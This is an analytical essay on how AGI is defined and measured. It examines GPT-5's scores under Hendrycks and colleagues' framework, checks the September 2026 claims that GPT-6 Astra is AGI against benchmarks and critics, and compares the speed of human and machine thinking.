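The definition specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Passing some published benchmarks is enough to earn the points. For example, a model earns both points for arithmetic if it solves over 95% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and passes checks for memorisation, such as rephrased questions. Passing other benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient, so a grader could still refuse the points to a model that reached the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals.

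The human standard also varies from item to item. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take it. In the pattern puzzles that test induction, a model earns nothing below the 50th percentile, half the points from there to the 90th, and full points above that. Someone who scored 100% overall would therefore be much more accomplished than an ordinary graduate, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Even being above the median on all ten abilities is unusual. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Because they are related, more people do, but still well under half.

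Some of the scoring rules are coarse. Visual perception has five tasks, and a model gets 2 points for mastering one and 4 for mastering all five, so mastering four earns no more than mastering one. The science items are more lenient, with full marks for any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

The largest gap in GPT-5's jagged profile is in storing new memories. It failed every test of this kind. Graders run these tests in a fresh session with external tools switched off. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. Users can hide such gaps with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into the context window to make up for missing long-term memory, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. These workarounds do well in a short demonstration, but when a job takes weeks they use a lot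 of computing power and eventually fail.

### How the combining rule changes the verdict

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Adding them assumes that a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5 gets 0 if the overall score is the lowest of the ten. It also gets 0 under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, because one of the scores is 0. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on how the scores are combined.

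The zero is fragile, however. This is what would happen if GPT-5 gained a few points for memory storage and nothing else changed:

| Points for memory storage | Sum | Geometric mean | Lowest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 30% |

If a model earned one more point, perhaps by remembering a user's punctuation preferences for a week, its geometric mean would rise by 49 percentage points. That jump is as hard to take at face value as the original 57%.

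Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule. For ability scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

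This penalises imbalance without letting a single zero reduce the whole score to zero. With a zero in the profile, M(p) is zero for every p from −1 to 0 but not for p above 0, and those higher values alone would give GPT-5 an average of about 22%. Fourati also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which adds only a little to the average, but the geometric mean depends heavily on the number chosen. For the 57% profile, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15%, while a thousandth gives 31%, although no memory test could distinguish those two levels of ability. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to what GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's ARC puzzles (about 10% to 18%, depending on the version of the model). That is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and need not match.

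The right rule for combining scores depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the job at hand. A system that answers single questions barely needs to store new memories, so adding up the other nine scores is reasonable. But running a building project for six months requires memory throughout, and skill at calculus can't make up for the lack of it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be "functionally impaired", and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

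Their definition avoids the problem because it reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%, and a system with full marks for everything scores 100% under any of these rules. The choice of rule matters again if the threshold is lower. Adam Khoja, a co-author, has estimated a 50% chance of a model scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. A system with full marks for nine abilities and 5 out of 10 for memory storage would reach exactly 95% if the scores are added. Its geometric mean would be 93% and its lowest ability 50%, both below the threshold.

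### Whether the weights and tests suit machines

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every ability equally because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but the same may not hold for AI. Equal weighting is reasonable given this uncertainty, but the choice of weights still affects the score. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weight of reasoning, working memory and memory storage instead would lower it to 52%.

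The choice of abilities matters at least as much. Burnell and colleagues also list ten, which they call faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. They put general knowledge under memory, reading under perception and writing under generation, and they give mathematics no faculty of its own. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, so it might well look weaker under their list.

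A short test can reveal a broad ability in a person because human abilities tend to go together. A machine's abilities may not, which raises a deeper doubt about using tests designed for people. GPT-4 got no credit for letter tasks such as counting the r's in "raspberry", but full marks for writing essays. Those results would be very puzzling in a child, but they are fairly simple to explain in GPT-4, which receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. The letter tasks therefore mostly measure how text enters the model, although the failure is real.

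Pattern puzzles show the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues test each model on a text version and a picture version. ZDNet Korea reports that current models were close to human level in text but did poorly at visual induction, and that the researchers suspected the models' perception more than their reasoning. A low score on the picture version could therefore lead a developer to work on reasoning when the fault is in perception. Testing the same ability in several formats, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, makes this mistake easier to catch.

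### A common factor in model scores

Researchers can measure whether AI systems that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and suggested that a single general factor, *g*, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores were missing.

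Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If five tests were unrelated, the best combination would capture about 20% of the variation, and if a single number predicted every score, it would capture 100%. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. For the 19 models with results on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, it was 90%.

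Part of that is progress over time. Newer models are better at everything, so scores on different abilities would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the common factor still captured 77%. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tended to be unusually good at science and coding.

The "fall" in the title rests on much less evidence. On four benchmarks, the common factor (the first component) captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models after that. Krakauer links the decline to models specialised for reasoning, but accepts that four models are too few to establish it. With only four models, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores. When Krakauer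 pooled models from all periods, the share on the same four benchmarks was still 93% at the end.

Krakauer also examined what remained after removing the common factor. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and coding, which may indicate two kinds of specialisation. Most of the other remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all pairs, and Krakauer takes this as evidence that the general factor masks specialised abilities. But the method itself produces an average of about −0.25, whatever the models are like, because subtracting a nearly equal mix of the five scores makes the remainders roughly cancel out.

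A common factor would be most useful for judging an AGI claim if it let evaluators predict abilities they had not tested. Krakauer's five core benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, so they can't support predictions about hearing or long-term memory. Correlations can also miss a weakness that every model shares, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage.

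Krakauer concludes that AI is not moving towards AGI, because its abilities are spreading out instead of converging on one factor. This follows only if general intelligence means correlation between abilities. If every model had full marks on every test, their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor, but most people would still call those models general.

### Scoring newer systems

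The framework from Burnell and colleagues has no overall score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others, so in practice its lowest ability is decisive. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the human sample. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and independent auditors. They also want a stated margin of uncertainty for each faculty, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

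They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and accept that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. This could change GPT-5's memory score, the most important number in its profile. If a harness saves notes between sessions, the system might pass some of the memory tests under this approach, but a grader following Hendrycks and colleagues could treat the notes as an external tool and switch them off.

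Burnell and colleagues have so far drawn profiles only for imaginary systems. They say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are old. In August 2026 their project website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. At least one of GPT-5's zeros probably no longer reflects what the best models can do. GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting item, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. On those games GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

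Astra's published results are still uneven. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on automating office workflows. Because the tests differ in difficulty and the percentages are not measured against people, these figures do not show a jagged profile in the sense used for GPT-5. A score of 41.4% could be better than most office workers would manage, or far worse. Measuring how far the total has moved since GPT-5's 57% would require giving Astra the same ten sets of tasks, including the ones that test what it remembers after a new session starts.

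## Checking the September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI was here or very nearly here.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's remarks ranged from tentative to definite. At a briefing before the launch, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He added that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He made his firmest statement, "I think we're there", after leaving readers to decide for themselves, according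 to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Because it includes an unreleased model, this claim is much harder to refute than "We're there", which could be false today. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports dozens of test results and makes no claim about AGI.

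On 6 September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X, congratulated OpenAI and noted that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* prints the whole post, which does not define AGI. Huang deleted an earlier version that gave the number of processors as 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

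Huang had made a weaker claim in March, when he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* (Field, 2026) reports that he seemed to retreat slightly afterwards. TechSpot (2026) adds that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. But in March he did at least give a test, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have also used a second standard, top-tier scores in professional and standardised exams.

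Under Huang's exam standard, AGI arguably arrived years before Astra, because GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam in 2023. His company standard remains untested. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that it was "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, had built such a business.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, which the scholarly AGI Society published on 10 September 2026, concludes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Both men's companies also stand to gain from the claim, since Nvidia sells AI chips and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

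### OpenAI's launch results

These are some of the percentages that OpenAI published, with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best Anthropic model in the same tables for comparison:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
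| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many fields | 57.2 | Not given | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

Astra scored close to the maximum in mathematics and more than doubled its predecessor's score on business workflows. But none of these figures comes with a human baseline. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks.

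Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and OpenAI reports each score as the best result from any setting. This is a fair way to find the most a model can do, but users have to choose a setting before they see the result, and the best setting may not be the same for every published score.

Astra's lead over other models was small and uneven. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its overall ability should therefore explain why Fable 5.1 was not one too.

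Some published scores changed after the release. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gave 57.7% for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's page later listed 57.9% and 99.9%. The ARC-AGI-3 score probably changed because OpenAI switched to the result from a different effort setting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists 98.6% for the highest effort setting and 99.9% for a lower one.

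OpenAI's page gives Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific work on a computer. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gave Astra 68.1% on the same version of the test and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. Astra is 0.2 points behind Gemini if OpenAI's figure is used and 3.3 points ahead if the Hindustan Times figure is used. Neither figure would settle whether Astra is an AGI. A score is also hard to check unless the person quoting it gives the date, the effort setting and the harness.

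### Results from other systems

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence about Astra, the model it released.

The society's own comparison has a similar gap, which it acknowledges. It relies on results from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. A later model will often do at least as well as an earlier one, but it can also get worse at something, so applying the earlier results to a later model is an inference.

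Sceptics can make this mistake too. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was that GPT-5.6 had needed three hours of his supervision the previous weekend to move old iTunes playlists to Spotify. Astra was supposed to be much better at operating a computer, so his experience is weak evidence about what Astra can do.

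### Task length and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results, which gives the model's chance of success on tasks of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

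Half the time is a low standard for work that nobody will check, and the horizon falls sharply at 80%. In the first results, from March 2025, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just under an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve with roughly that slope has a simple formula:

chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. If a model with an eight-hour horizon followed this curve, it would have a horizon of two hours at 80% reliability, 53 minutes at 90% and about five minutes at 99%. Other models may have steeper or flatter curves, so the 80% figure has to come from data.

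People also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR recorded how often its human experts succeeded, yet usually reports horizons at fixed levels of reliability, such as 80%. If experts finish only 60% of eight-hour tasks, a model that also finishes 60% has matched them, despite falling well short of 80%. This is a strong objection when the claim is about matching people, but an employer who needs the work to be right will still care about the 80% figure.

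The METR measure can't settle a claim about AGI by itself, because its tasks are mainly in software. It is also of limited use in the week of a launch, since METR says it may publish figures some time after a release and may skip some models.

OpenAI published a different measure of reliability for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor it released in November. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt could produce that figure, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62, but so could a model that always gets the same 62.5% of questions right and always misses the rest. The second model would be less accurate on a single attempt but easier to manage, because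 its users could learn which questions not to give it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks can overstate ability at real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather its own context and use tools, and graders hold the work to the standard they expect of a colleague. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%.

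*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

A model can average 65% and still finish nothing to the required standard because the graders give credit for parts of a job. A research report with the right data and clear charts would earn some credit, but an editor would send it back if it missed the main finding. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out what mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a serious weakness in a system meant to work alone, since it has to judge when a draft is good enough.

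The results also depend on which humans the models are compared with. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with specialised staff, so a model could fail all of Epoch's tasks and still outperform most people at many other kinds of work.

### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had published at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

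1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
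8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any adult could do the seventh, eighth or ninth. To reach eight, a system has to succeed at one or more of those three. Astra's results on unfamiliar games and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that it can do the fourth and tenth tasks, so it would need to succeed at six more.

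The market-research firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim about Astra and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. It objects that several of the ten tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a different definition, based on a well-educated adult. The first point is fair, at least for the tasks that call for prize-winning work. But Marcus and Brundage published their list more than a year and a half before Astra's release, so they didn't raise the standard to exclude it.

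Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. One such failure would count against a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but Walsh gave no example, so his statement was a prediction. Rebecca Johnson, an AI researcher at the University of Sydney, said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by. That is a better reason to withhold a verdict than to conclude, as she did, that Astra has not achieved AGI.

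ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, despite Astra's near-perfect score on its test. This was consistent with its announcement when it launched the test that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly before Brockman's briefing that AGI was "sort of" here, or close. In the same interview he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed with the description but thought the term mattered to OpenAI's fundraising.

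### The verdict under each family of definitions

| Family | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people on tasks | Not shown | Excellent mathematics and strong computer use cover only part of what people do |
| Economic value | Not shown | The launch results include no comparison with workers across most paid work |
| Ability to learn | Partly supported | It learned unfamiliar games efficiently, but people can learn much else |
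| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | Competent requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, including learning new ones |

A claim judged "not shown" could still be true. On the economic definition, for example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch. The missing result might have helped the claim or hurt it. Epoch's test counts against the claim, but only for one employer's work. If paid work includes physical jobs, there is further evidence against it. Hindustan Times reports that Astra scored 29.8% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 64.9% for Fable 5.2.

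Halperin looks for economic evidence in interest rates. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%, but Astra's release barely moved them. This is evidence about investors' expectations, which depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

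A launch table doesn't contain the results needed to choose between Emerging and Competent in Levels of AGI. An evaluator would need a broad list of tasks, and skilled adults' scores on them.

Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, makes a claim about AGI that others can check. Mollick first defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he said excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He then gave Claude Fable 5.2 a range of hard assignments, including designing games for a tiny keyboard and planning a business. He judged it "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Another evaluator could reject his definition, or accept it and repeat the assignments to check his result.

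## Comparing how fast people and machines think

The usual argument that machines will outthink people is that their parts are faster. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at up to the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

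Bostrom calls the possible result "speed superintelligence". *Speed superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A common illustration is a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds.

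The arithmetic is right, but the illustration assumes that the machine can already do whatever a human mind does and that its thinking speeds up as much as its parts do.

### Why fast parts don't give equally fast thought

Bostrom himself explains why the second assumption is doubtful. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can fire only 100 times in half a second, so anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row. People can recognise a friend's face in that time because the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using nearly 100 billion of them at the same time.

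In the simplest designs, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, has 31 billion weights, so it needs about 62 billion operations per token. A processor that carried out 2 billion operations a second, one after another, would take 31 seconds to produce one token and about five minutes to write a ten-token sentence. It would write more slowly than a small child, even though its parts would be ten million times faster than neurons.

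Real systems avoid this by doing many operations at once, as the brain does. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens a second on an Nvidia rack that holds 256 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The rack handled one request at a time, which gives the highest speed for a single user. Even then, a clock running at 2 billion cycles a second would tick about 580,000 times between tokens.

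More chips can't remove all of the delay, because some steps depend on the results of others. A neural network calculates in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. The model also normally has to choose one token before it can start on the next. Chips also have to wait for data, and Tom's Hardware reports that fetching weights from memory accounts for most of the delay in producing a token. The chips in the Nvidia rack avoid this by keeping the weights on board, but each holds only about 500 megabytes, so even Gemma needs about 62 of them, and a very large model would need more than a thousand.

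Er (2026), writing for the chipmaker Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that larger and more intelligent models respond more slowly because they need more computation and move more data. Cerebras sells hardware meant to ease this trade-off, but the trade-off is real, so the fastest model available today is unlikely to be the most intelligent.

Signal speed matters partly because it limits how large a mind can be. If a signal must cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds at 120 metres a second, the brain can't be more than 60 centimetres across. A machine whose signals travel at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across with the same round-trip time. Bostrom's comparison is therefore at least as good a support for claims about how big machines could become as for claims about how quickly they think.

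### Words per minute

Writing speed is easier to compare because anyone can time it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Ultrafast service would run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The New York Times (2024) reports a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for spoken instruction.

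The table converts tokens to words at three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English.

| Writer or speaker | Words per minute | Multiple of speaking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 | 0.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 0.75 |
| Person narrating | 160 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 2,400 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to about 34,000 | 210 |
| Gemma 4 31B on the Nvidia rack | about 154,000 | 960 |

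These models write 15 to about 1,000 times as fast as a person talks. That advantage is large, but thousands of times smaller than the ten-million-fold speed difference between chips and neurons.

A model that writes faster than a person doesn't necessarily think faster. Current models usually reason by writing, and they may produce thousands of tokens before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 54 tokens a second, its answer arrives after about six minutes. A person who sees the answer in two minutes and types it in ten seconds answers sooner.

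### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure human thinking in bits, a unit that works for any task. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely options supplies 10 bits, because ten such questions are enough to identify the choice.

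The estimate for typing is 10 bits a second, which comes from multiplying 2 words a second by 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character. A character carries only about 1 bit because English is predictable. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Tommy Cherry studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds in one record solve. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

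Ten bits a second is a rough average of quite different rates. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for pressing the right button in response to a signal to 30–50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what the researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured by sounds but about 13 when measured by words.

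The main criticism is that the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are recorded ten times a second. This overstates the information, because it treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. But the true rate could be far below 465 bits a second and still be well above 10.

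Zheng and Meister can answer that they were measuring choices. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the count. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memory. Jiang adds that all of these estimates come from behaviour, so the brain could still contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, and only experiments can show whether it does.

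This matters because it is easy to compare a person's choices with a machine's raw data. A person looks fast on raw data too, since the light-sensitive cone cells in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Under the typing formula, GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed produces about 200 bits a second, or 20 times the advanced typist's rate, which is the same as the ratio of their words per minute.

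Zheng and Meister go further and predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". This doesn't follow, because more computing power speeds up a method that works, but a person or a machine still has to find the method.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

People also seem to follow only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. A company can avoid this limit by running many copies of a model at once, which produces more thinking per hour without making any single copy faster.

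In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, which settles the question posed by the Navier–Stokes problem. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started.

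Multiplying the two figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is a rough upper limit, because some agents started late, when OpenAI moved them from other problems during the run.

The 440 years of thinking were divided among many agents, none of which worked on the problem for longer than 88 hours, so they aren't equivalent to one mind thinking for 440 years. OpenAI also told some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so part of the effort went into seeking a proof that was never found. Agents working side by side will also have repeated some of each other's work. A single mind with 440 years could have used what it learned in the first century to plan the second, though it would have had fewer independent ideas to choose from.

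Little of the result came from the speed of each agent. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem over 880,000 agent-hours. That is about 41 tokens a second each, slightly below the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent writing at that pace day and night would have needed a century to produce as much text. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour.

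Large numbers help most when the work divides into independent parts. In this project, separate groups could try separate approaches, but some steps had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), which comes to about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. OpenAI put most of its resources into Navier–Stokes only after seeing that solution, which it gave to the agents as a starting point. Later its staff used a separate AI tool, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Finally, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

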